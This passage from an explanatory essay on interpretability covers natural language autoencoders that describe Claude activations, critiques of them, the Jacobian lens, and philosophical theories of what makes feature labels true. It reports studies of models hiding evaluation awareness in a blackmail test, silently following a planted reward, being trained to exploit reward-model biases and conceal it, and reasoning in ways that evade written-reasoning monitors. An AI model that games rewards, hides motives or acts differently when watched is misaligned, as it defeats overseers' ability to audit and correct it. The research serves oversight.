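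Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the original activation at the line break:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × (Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖)

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the layer they used in Opus may not be the one that matters most for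 the rhyme, or that the plan may be spread over several tokens.

The edited text mentioned mice repeatedly, so the difference vector may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, odd numbers became more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

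### How often the text is right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built five evaluations around information that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they tried, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Opus 4.6 NLA. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The researchers add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the evaluations show that training helps, but not that an NLA reveals anything a reader couldn't have worked out from the text.

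The texts also contain many false statements. The text for the couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from the NLA's texts and check them. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and the false ones were usually related to the subject of the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage hadn't mentioned. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

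These results explain the researchers' advice to read for recurring themes instead of single claims. They list other limits too:

- The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain.
- Nobody can trace a phrase back to a particular part of the activation.
- An NLA reads one layer, and the choice of layer can decide whether it finds something.
- It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce some 5 million tokens of text.

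### Suspicions that Claude didn't write down

The most important use so far has been in safety tests. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and it may not mention this. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the NLA's texts showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

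The percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled. If the program that grades the texts wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rare there, but they could be more common on exam-like questions, since the hardest part of designing the grader was getting it to distinguish "this is an evaluation" from descriptions of a task's format. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, and even tokens right next to a written suspicion produced texts that didn't mention one.

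One experiment tested AI auditors on a version of Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was known to the researchers. They had trained the model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One result was that it put chocolate in recipes. Auditors with an NLA identified the underlying motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLA's own training text never mentioned these biases, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the audited model and so inherited what that model had learned. An NLA trained at a later layer named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

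### Does text that rebuilds an activation describe it?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the criterion at the centre of the method. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training judges a text only by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it.
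3. A text can identify an activation and still say something false about what it does in the model.
4. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the text is right about what the activation does.

In their example, a text says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state. Deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed ĥ. Weakening the state and observing the output would distinguish the three versions, because they imply different effects.

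The first premise describes how the method works, and the third is hard to deny. The second is less certain for real NLAs, where a phrase about purpose may carry information that the rest of the text lacks. Šekrst and Geld accept that such phrases can move the reconstruction, as "rewarded" and "penalised" did, but reply that a phrase is scored on where it moves the vector, whether or not it is true. Their examples are idealised, and they didn't measure how often a false statement of purpose scores as well as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several open models, so researchers could now measure this.

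The existing evidence is compatible with the objection. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the texts, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction most, a false but related claim less, and an unrelated claim least, though the trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the score rewards closeness and truth matters only because true claims tend to be close. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasons.

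The strongest reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an NLA's text as a hypothesis and test it with further checks, which can fail and don't depend on the reconstruction score. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without comment. The NLA's texts suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis using dictionary features confirmed this.

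But a check may cover only part of a text. In the rigged-tool case, the NLA's texts also mentioned deception where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The feature analysis supports the account of the arithmetic, but it didn't test the word "deception", which is the word most likely to alarm a reader.

Evaluation awareness is the hardest case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their measure of it was higher on tests than in ordinary use, fell or stayed level when they made test prompts more realistic, and moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave in the same way. This is a good reply to the first two results but a less convincing one to the third, because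 the steering vectors came from comparing two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. So the NLA probably detects something about testing, but it is still unclear whether the model believes it is being tested or only represents the idea of a test.

Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are least available where people most need them. Researchers can search training data for the cause of an unexpected answer in Russian, but they have no record of a production model's hidden aims. The auditing experiment helps somewhat, because success in finding a planted motive is a reason to take similar findings seriously elsewhere. But the success rate was only 12–15%, so failing to find a hidden motive is weak evidence that there isn't one.

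One proposal is to separate the parts of a text that identify an activation from the parts that describe what it does, and to mark the latter as hypotheses until researchers have tested them by intervention. Researchers should also report the rate of false claims about the input with every text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. A suggested first test, which is easy to run, is to edit a clause and see whether ĥ changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two values of ĥ, as in the rhyme experiment.

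### Where the sentences get their meaning

Human meaning enters an NLA through the summaries used at the start of training, although nobody labels anything by hand. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries from a prompt to list the four or five features most important for predicting the next token. The prompt included suggested kinds of feature, such as grammar, genre, tone and the direction of an argument. Claude saw only the passage, not the activation, so the summaries are a language model's guesses, in categories people chose, about what another model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format of short paragraphs with topic headings lasted through the rest of training.

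When the researchers left this stage out, the text in some early runs degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The text can therefore allow good reconstruction without having any meaning a person could recognise. The summaries and the penalty keep it in ordinary language.

With both in place, the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry the information. Paraphrasing the finished NLAs' texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which we wouldn't expect if the models were using a hidden code. This is good evidence that the reconstructor responds to what the text means, but it doesn't show that the text describes the activation accurately.

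The other source is the language of the models' training data. Both halves of an NLA began as copies of a model trained mostly on human writing, in which words like "suspects", "plans" and "deceives" describe people. Šekrst and Geld argue that a model's vocabulary for describing itself comes from its training, not from observing its own states, and that the verbalizer has the same vocabulary. The verbalizer may write "suspects a test" when "resembles the format of a test" would fit the activation equally well. It may also lack words for some of what it receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour couldn't describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it.

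### Words instead of sentences

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler way to read a whole activation, and it yields a ranked list of words. *Returning to the Neuron Basis* used it to read what single neurons write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced it for complete activations. The calculation is much the same as for a neuron, with the activation h in place of the vector that the neuron writes, so the score of token t is

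uₜ · Norm(Jh)

where uₜ and J are as before, and the researchers averaged J over 1,000 prompts. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends, on average, to make the model write now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has a definite basis in the model's average behaviour, and no second language model is there to embellish it. But the basic method finds only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, reduced the noise by fitting a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

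A reader still has to turn the list into a claim. For example, "fake" and "fictional" could mean that the model has recognised a test or that it is reading a story. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the lens useful but limited in practice and suggests using it to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

### Use in monitoring

Inspecting activations directly became more important to Anthropic's interpretability team in 2026, as its priorities shifted towards near-term safety work. One reason, Lindsey writes in the team's December update, is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor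 than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that inspect activations could catch some of the problems that would otherwise be missed.

Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits before releasing models, but considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. They also make errors. An NLA text that mentions deception gives investigators a reason to look further, but they can't take the lack of any mention as a sign of safety, because NLAs have missed suspicions that Claude had written down.

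## What makes a label true

Two labels for the same feature can score equally well on every test but have different meanings. To call one of them true, we need some idea of what gives a feature its meaning. Philosophers have long debated the same question about brains, asking what makes a state about dogs rather than horses. Their answers also bear on whether people discover a feature's meaning or supply it.

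Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow from this debate the distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the part that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents. A label is a claim about the content. Researchers use "feature" for both vehicle and content, which makes it easy to forget that finding a vehicle and working out its content are separate jobs.

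### One silent feature

Karne's "Olympic athletes" feature fired on a Serbian sentence about a skier when it was written in Latin script, but not when it was written in Cyrillic. The record of when the feature fired fits two interpretations. The feature may stand for Olympic athletes and have failed to detect one, or it may stand for something narrower, such as "athletes in familiar kinds of text", in which case it worked correctly and the label is wrong.

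This is a version of the disjunction problem, a name that *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse also causes in poor light. If a state stands for whatever causes it, this one stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", so we can't say that the horse caused an error, as we would like to. *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins's chapter on Fodor, pairs this with the reverse problem, that not all cats cause the mental symbol for cats. The silent feature is an example of the reverse problem. In both cases, we can always redefine the concept to match whatever activates the feature, but then the feature can never be wrong.

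### Meaning as reliable correlation

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, built meaning out of information, by which he meant a lawful dependence of a signal on its source. In his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. He had several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. If C indicates B with probability 0.91, and B indicates A with probability 0.91, then C may indicate A with a probability of only about 0.83. Information would disappear along a chain in which every link was good enough.

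Few features would meet this standard in all text. But Dretske allowed some background conditions to count as fixed. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring could in theory turn to putty, because we set that possibility aside. He admitted that the choice of which possibilities to set aside is partly pragmatic.

The definition also concerns only what follows when the signal occurs. If the athletes feature fires only on text about athletes, its firing carries the information that the text is about athletes, even if the feature misses many such texts. The misses matter to someone who concludes, when the feature doesn't fire, that the text is not about athletes.

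But information alone doesn't determine which of the two labels is true. A signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Similarly, if the feature fires only on athletes in familiar text, its firing carries information about both the athletes and the text. Information in Dretske's sense also can't be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if a state could represent only the information it carries, it could never misrepresent anything.

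Dretske's solution was that a state means what it developed to indicate during learning. A child who has learned the concept of a bird and then calls an airplane "bird" has made a mistake, because the state in the child's head developed in response to birds. When two properties occur together, we can find out which one the state developed to indicate by testing it on something that has only one of them. For example, everything that is water contains oxygen, so a child who seems to have learned to recognise water might have learned to recognise oxygen instead. We can tell which by showing the child rust, which contains oxygen but isn't water.

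Labellers can run the same kind of test by trying the feature on familiar text without athletes and on text about athletes in many unfamiliar scripts. If it fires on neither, its firing depends partly on familiarity, which supports the narrower label. If it misses only a few sentences in one script, the broad label with occasional errors is more plausible.

Fodor objected that learning doesn't rule out the disjunction. An airplane shown to the child during the lessons might have set off the same state, so perhaps the child learned "bird or airplane". He also doubted that learning has a clear end point. This second objection is weaker for a neural network, whose training stops at a recorded step, but the first applies in full. Dretske later gave function a larger part in his theory, and Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that this attempt to combine correlation with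 function also fails.

Strong correlations between models don't establish what their features mean either. The 2024 paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed that large models come to represent the world in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. That would be a reason to think people discover meanings. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence compares how models arrange their activations and can't show what any activation is about. They also cite a 2026 follow-up in which many of the similarities disappeared after a correction for chance agreement, which grows with model size.

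### Meaning as what training selected for

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan ties meaning to function by arguing that natural selection or learning fixes what a state is supposed to represent. She adds that the state is supposed to represent this only in conditions like those that shaped it. For example, people are good at recognising faces because different people usually have different faces. They can still confuse identical twins, but that doesn't change what the ability is for.

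On this theory, what a state means depends on how the rest of the system uses it. David Papineau's essay *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. In a network, the later layers correspond to the monkeys that hear the call.

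If training shaped the athletes feature because later layers used it to predict what follows mentions of athletes, then detecting athletes is its function. On this account, its failure to respond to athletes in Serbian Cyrillic text, which the model has probably seen rarely, is a malfunction in unusual conditions, and the label is still true. Researchers could look for evidence of this function in saved copies of the model from different stages of training, which might show when the feature appeared and which predictions improved. They could also retrain a small model with more Cyrillic, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution in this way.

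The theory is awkward to apply to a dictionary entry, though. The entry comes from training the sparse autoencoder, which rewarded sparse and accurate reconstruction, and not from training the language model. The threshold that sets weak activations to zero is also part of the dictionary. If the model's activation on the Cyrillic sentence points towards athletes but falls just below the threshold, the dictionary does not register the athlete, although the model may still represent it. Researchers can check this by reading the value before the threshold is applied.

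What a feature represents can also be somewhat vague. Millikan argues that a frog's eye doesn't represent "black speck" when the frog catches a fly, because catching specks doesn't help the frog survive. But she sees no principled way to choose between "fly", "food" and a description of the fly's proteins. Similarly, training rewards a language model for predicting tokens, so we could ask whether the feature stands for athletes, for mentions of athletes, or for text in which words like "medal" are likely to come next.

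The best-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living man. The copy has no history, so on this theory its thoughts have no content, although it behaves just as the man would. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network, the resulting features would have no content, although their labels would predict behaviour just as well as the trained network's. Millikan replies that such an accident is so improbable that a theory needn't allow for it. Landau and Keren prefer an answer from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but says they can acquire it as he learns from success and failure.

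*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different objection to teleosemantics, the family of theories to which Millikan's belongs. It argues that these theories take for granted a system that already uses its states in an organised way, so they can't explain how such a system arises. This matters less to labellers, who start with a model that already works.

### Meaning as a role in the system

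Conceptual role semantics identifies a state's meaning with its role inside the system, which includes what activates it, what it activates, and how it combines with other states. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) reports that several researchers consider this a natural theory for language models. The theory can be applied without a training history, and researchers can study a feature's role directly by tracing its connections.

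To judge the silent feature, they would look at the rest of the model. Karne suggests that a more general feature may fire when a specific one doesn't. If a general sports feature fires on the Cyrillic sentence and supplies later layers with the same information, the model still handles the sentence as it handles others about athletes, using a different part. "Olympic athletes" would then be a fair description of the silent feature's role but a poor guide to when the feature performs it. If no other feature supplies the information and the model fails to track the skier's occupation, the silent feature's role seems limited to some kinds of text, and the narrower label seems better.

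The main difficulty is that a state's role inside a system doesn't determine what it refers to outside. If a model were trained on text with "left" and "right" swapped everywhere, its features for the two words would relate to each other and to the rest of the model exactly as in an ordinary model, but each would stand for the opposite direction. Harding describes how we could deal with this by adding a causal theory of reference or by counting connections that extend beyond the model into the world. The difficulty is smaller for a label like "plural nouns", which concerns the text itself, than for "Olympic athletes", which refers to people.

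It is also unclear which connections determine a feature's meaning. If all of them do, a little fine-tuning could change the meaning of every feature connected to the ones it altered. Most people would say that a feature can gain a new connection and keep its meaning, but then somebody has to decide which connections are essential.

### Meaning as the best overall interpretation

Davidson thought that we work out what people mean together with what they believe, by looking for the interpretation that makes them mostly consistent and right. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it helps to predict its behaviour. In one of his examples, which Millikan discusses, a chess program that always brings its queen out early thinks it should do so, even if its code contains no such instruction.

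An interpreter would first ask the model about the Cyrillic sentence. If it answers that the man is a skier, we should credit the model with recognising an athlete, regardless of what one feature does. For the feature, we would choose the label that makes the most sense of its behaviour as a whole. A few failures to activate are easiest to treat as errors, while consistent failure to activate on Cyrillic text favours the narrower label. In some cases between these, Dennett would say there is no fact about which label is right.

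Millikan's reply to Dennett applies well to labels. Suppose we can see a small corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We should expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if we think somebody drew it as a map. Similarly, a label that describes a pattern in 40 passages gives us reason to expect it to fit the next million only if something about the model explains why it fits.

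### Rival labels with equal scores

When two labels score equally, the test is often just too small to distinguish them. Suppose that 1% of passages are about athletes, 0.1% are in Serbian Cyrillic, and the two properties are independent. The labels "Olympic athletes" and "athletes in familiar text" then make different predictions only on passages about athletes in Serbian Cyrillic, which are about 1 in 100,000. In a detection test with 50 activating and 50 other passages, the activating ones can't include any of these, because the feature doesn't activate on them, and the chance that the others include one is about 0.05%. A sample with more of these passages would distinguish the labels.

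The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the more radical claim in *Word and Object* (1960) that all the possible evidence would fit several translations of a language, and that there is no further fact about which one is correct. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and a suitable translation of that word can make the answer fit either translation of "gavagai".

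Researchers can do more than Quine's linguist, because they can change both the text and the model's internal state. Changing the text lets them separate properties that usually occur together. For example, a passage about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad contains much of the vocabulary of the Olympics but mentions no athletes.

Changing the internal state would be especially informative for the silent feature. Researchers could turn it on while the model reads the Cyrillic sentence, at the strength it has in the English version, and then ask the model what the skier does for a living or what he is training for. If the answers improve, later layers can use the feature in Cyrillic, which would support "Olympic athletes" as the label and suggest that the model fails to activate the feature in that script. If the answers don't change, either later layers don't use the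 feature in Cyrillic or they already have the information from elsewhere. Adding a random direction of the same strength would be a useful control.

Even a successful intervention wouldn't show whether a feature stands for "athletes" or "mentions of athletes", because turning the feature up should have the same effect whichever label is right. Two properties may also be too closely correlated in the training data for the model to treat them separately. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact of the matter about which one the model represents.

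Quine claimed much more indeterminacy than this. In his argument, a translator compensates for an odd translation of one word by changing the translations of others. We could similarly relabel an "athletes" feature as "text from the sports pages" and change the labels of all the connected features to match. Millikan argues that this kind of indeterminacy requires a theory in which the meaning of every concept depends on its neighbours. If function fixes meaning, any unclear cases are local. We may be unable to decide whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "food", but still have no doubt that the frog is detecting a fly and not a leopard.

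### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models, without trying to choose between the theories. Suppose a model performs some task, h is its activation at one place, and Z is a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

**Information.** The activations must carry information about Z. The test is whether a probe trained on the activations can predict Z for inputs it hasn't seen. The reasoning uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing h reduces our uncertainty about Z:

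I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss of the probe

where H(Z) is the uncertainty before we know h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

**Use.** The model must use this information for the task. The test is to change h so that probes become less certain about Z but predict other properties as before, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number makes the two equally likely, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still favors the singular verb.

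**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activation to be wrong about Z. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we would change h to indicate a noun and leave everything else alone. BERT should then be more likely to accept the sentence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a looser version of the third test, in which it is enough that an intervention can mislead the model about Z in a predictable way. Several earlier results show what meeting or failing the criteria looks like:

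| Criterion | A result that meets it | A result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Probes predicted many chess concepts from the trained AlphaZero network | They typically couldn't do so from the network before training |
| Use | Turning down the second "green" feature changed the hex code the model gave for green | Turning down the same feature had no effect on the colour the model gave for grass |
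| Misrepresentation (looser version) | Changing dictionary features could make Gemma 2 2B misplace a city, with a score of 0.72 | Groups of GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by their labels changed answers about as rarely as random groups |

The "green" feature is in both columns because Harding's criteria are relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this relativity makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It would be odd to say that a feature represents green when the model is writing web pages and represents nothing when it is describing grass. But the relativity also has the advantage of forcing researchers to say where they tested a label.

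None of these results fully meets the requirement to leave other properties unchanged, which is the hardest part of the method. The overlapping directions for coffee, football and tax law in the first section show why. If we remove everything along the coffee direction from a text about football, its stored pair becomes (0.75, −0.43) and its football read-out falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the intervention was supposed to affect only coffee. Harding makes this criticism of iterative null-space projection, a popular technique that repeatedly removes the directions from which a probe can predict Z. She suggests training probes for other relevant properties and penalising any intervention that changes their predictions, but nobody can train a probe for every property.

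Research on whether models represent truth has gone through a similar series of tests. According to Williams and colleagues, early studies trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and one study called the result the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such probes failed to generalise, and argued that a belief must also affect behaviour in the right way. Later researchers built better datasets and used interventions to show that the directions they found affected the model's output.

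Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes, although it adds requirements of coherence and uniformity for beliefs. The criterion seems worth keeping for labels, because the dispute over the silent feature is about whether it made an error, and correcting the supposed error is one of the few ways to find out. Harding herself calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and says they do little to determine exactly what a state represents.

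### What counts as one concept

"Athletes in familiar text" sounds like an artificial category, and "Olympic athletes" sounds like a natural one. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin asked in 1985 what makes a concept like the second one coherent. The usual answer, that its members are similar, is not enough, because any two things are similar in countless ways and something has to determine which similarities count. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, and both weigh less than two tonnes.

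Murphy and Medin argued that a concept holds together when people's theories about the world explain why its members belong together. If a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, we may conclude that he is drunk. We do so because our understanding of what alcohol does explains the behaviour, even though jumping into pools isn't part of our definition of drunkenness.

Labellers rely on their own theories when they decide whether a feature has one meaning. A feature that fires on funerals, elections and inaugurations can look like a mixture of meanings until we learn that it makes the word "day" more likely. Estimates of how many neurons have a single purpose depend partly on such judgements.

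A less personal standard is to group inputs by how the model processes them. If later layers process funerals and elections alike, the two belong together in the model, even if people have no word for the combination. By this standard, "athletes in familiar text" could be a good category for a model, because the same words in a rare script may need different processing. People still choose the name and decide how similar the processing must be, but they discover the pattern of processing in the model.

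### Labels as tools

Many researchers would say that a label doesn't need to be true in any deeper sense, as long as it helps people predict and control the model. Williams and colleagues take a similar approach to choosing features, and reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and interpretability researchers could likewise judge a set of features by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Feature splitting would then be less worrying, because a coarse dictionary and a fine one could each be right for a different purpose.

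On this view, how good a label is depends only on who uses it and how often it misleads them. "Olympic athletes" is a good label for sorting English news stories but a bad one for monitoring Serbian websites. The longer label, "athletes in familiar text", would help only people who know which kinds of text are familiar to the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Explanations depend on values, because someone who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly. They also depend on theory, since even a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels, assumes that features are sparse and lie along directions in activation space.

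But they also think the model contains something for an explanation to get right. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given set of data. Predicting the right output through the wrong steps is not enough, which rules out many convenient explanations. Because faithfulness depends on the data, a label can be faithful for English and unfaithful for Serbian Cyrillic. However, two labels that predict the same activations on all the data are equally faithful, so this standard doesn't distinguish between them.

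It is hard to know which view most researchers hold. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classified the assumptions of five papers and found that three treated the structures in networks as human constructions and none treated them as real structures that science discovers. The sample is small and only one person classified it, so the result shows little about the field.

The practical view is attractive for everyday labelling because it requires only evidence that researchers can collect. But a label can be useful for the wrong reason, as "references to coffee" is for the "coff" feature until a text mentions a coffin. To know whether a label will stay useful in untested situations, we need to know what the feature responds to and how the model uses it, which is most of what the other theories require. This matters particularly for a label such as "deception", because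 people want to rely on it in situations where they can't check the answer.
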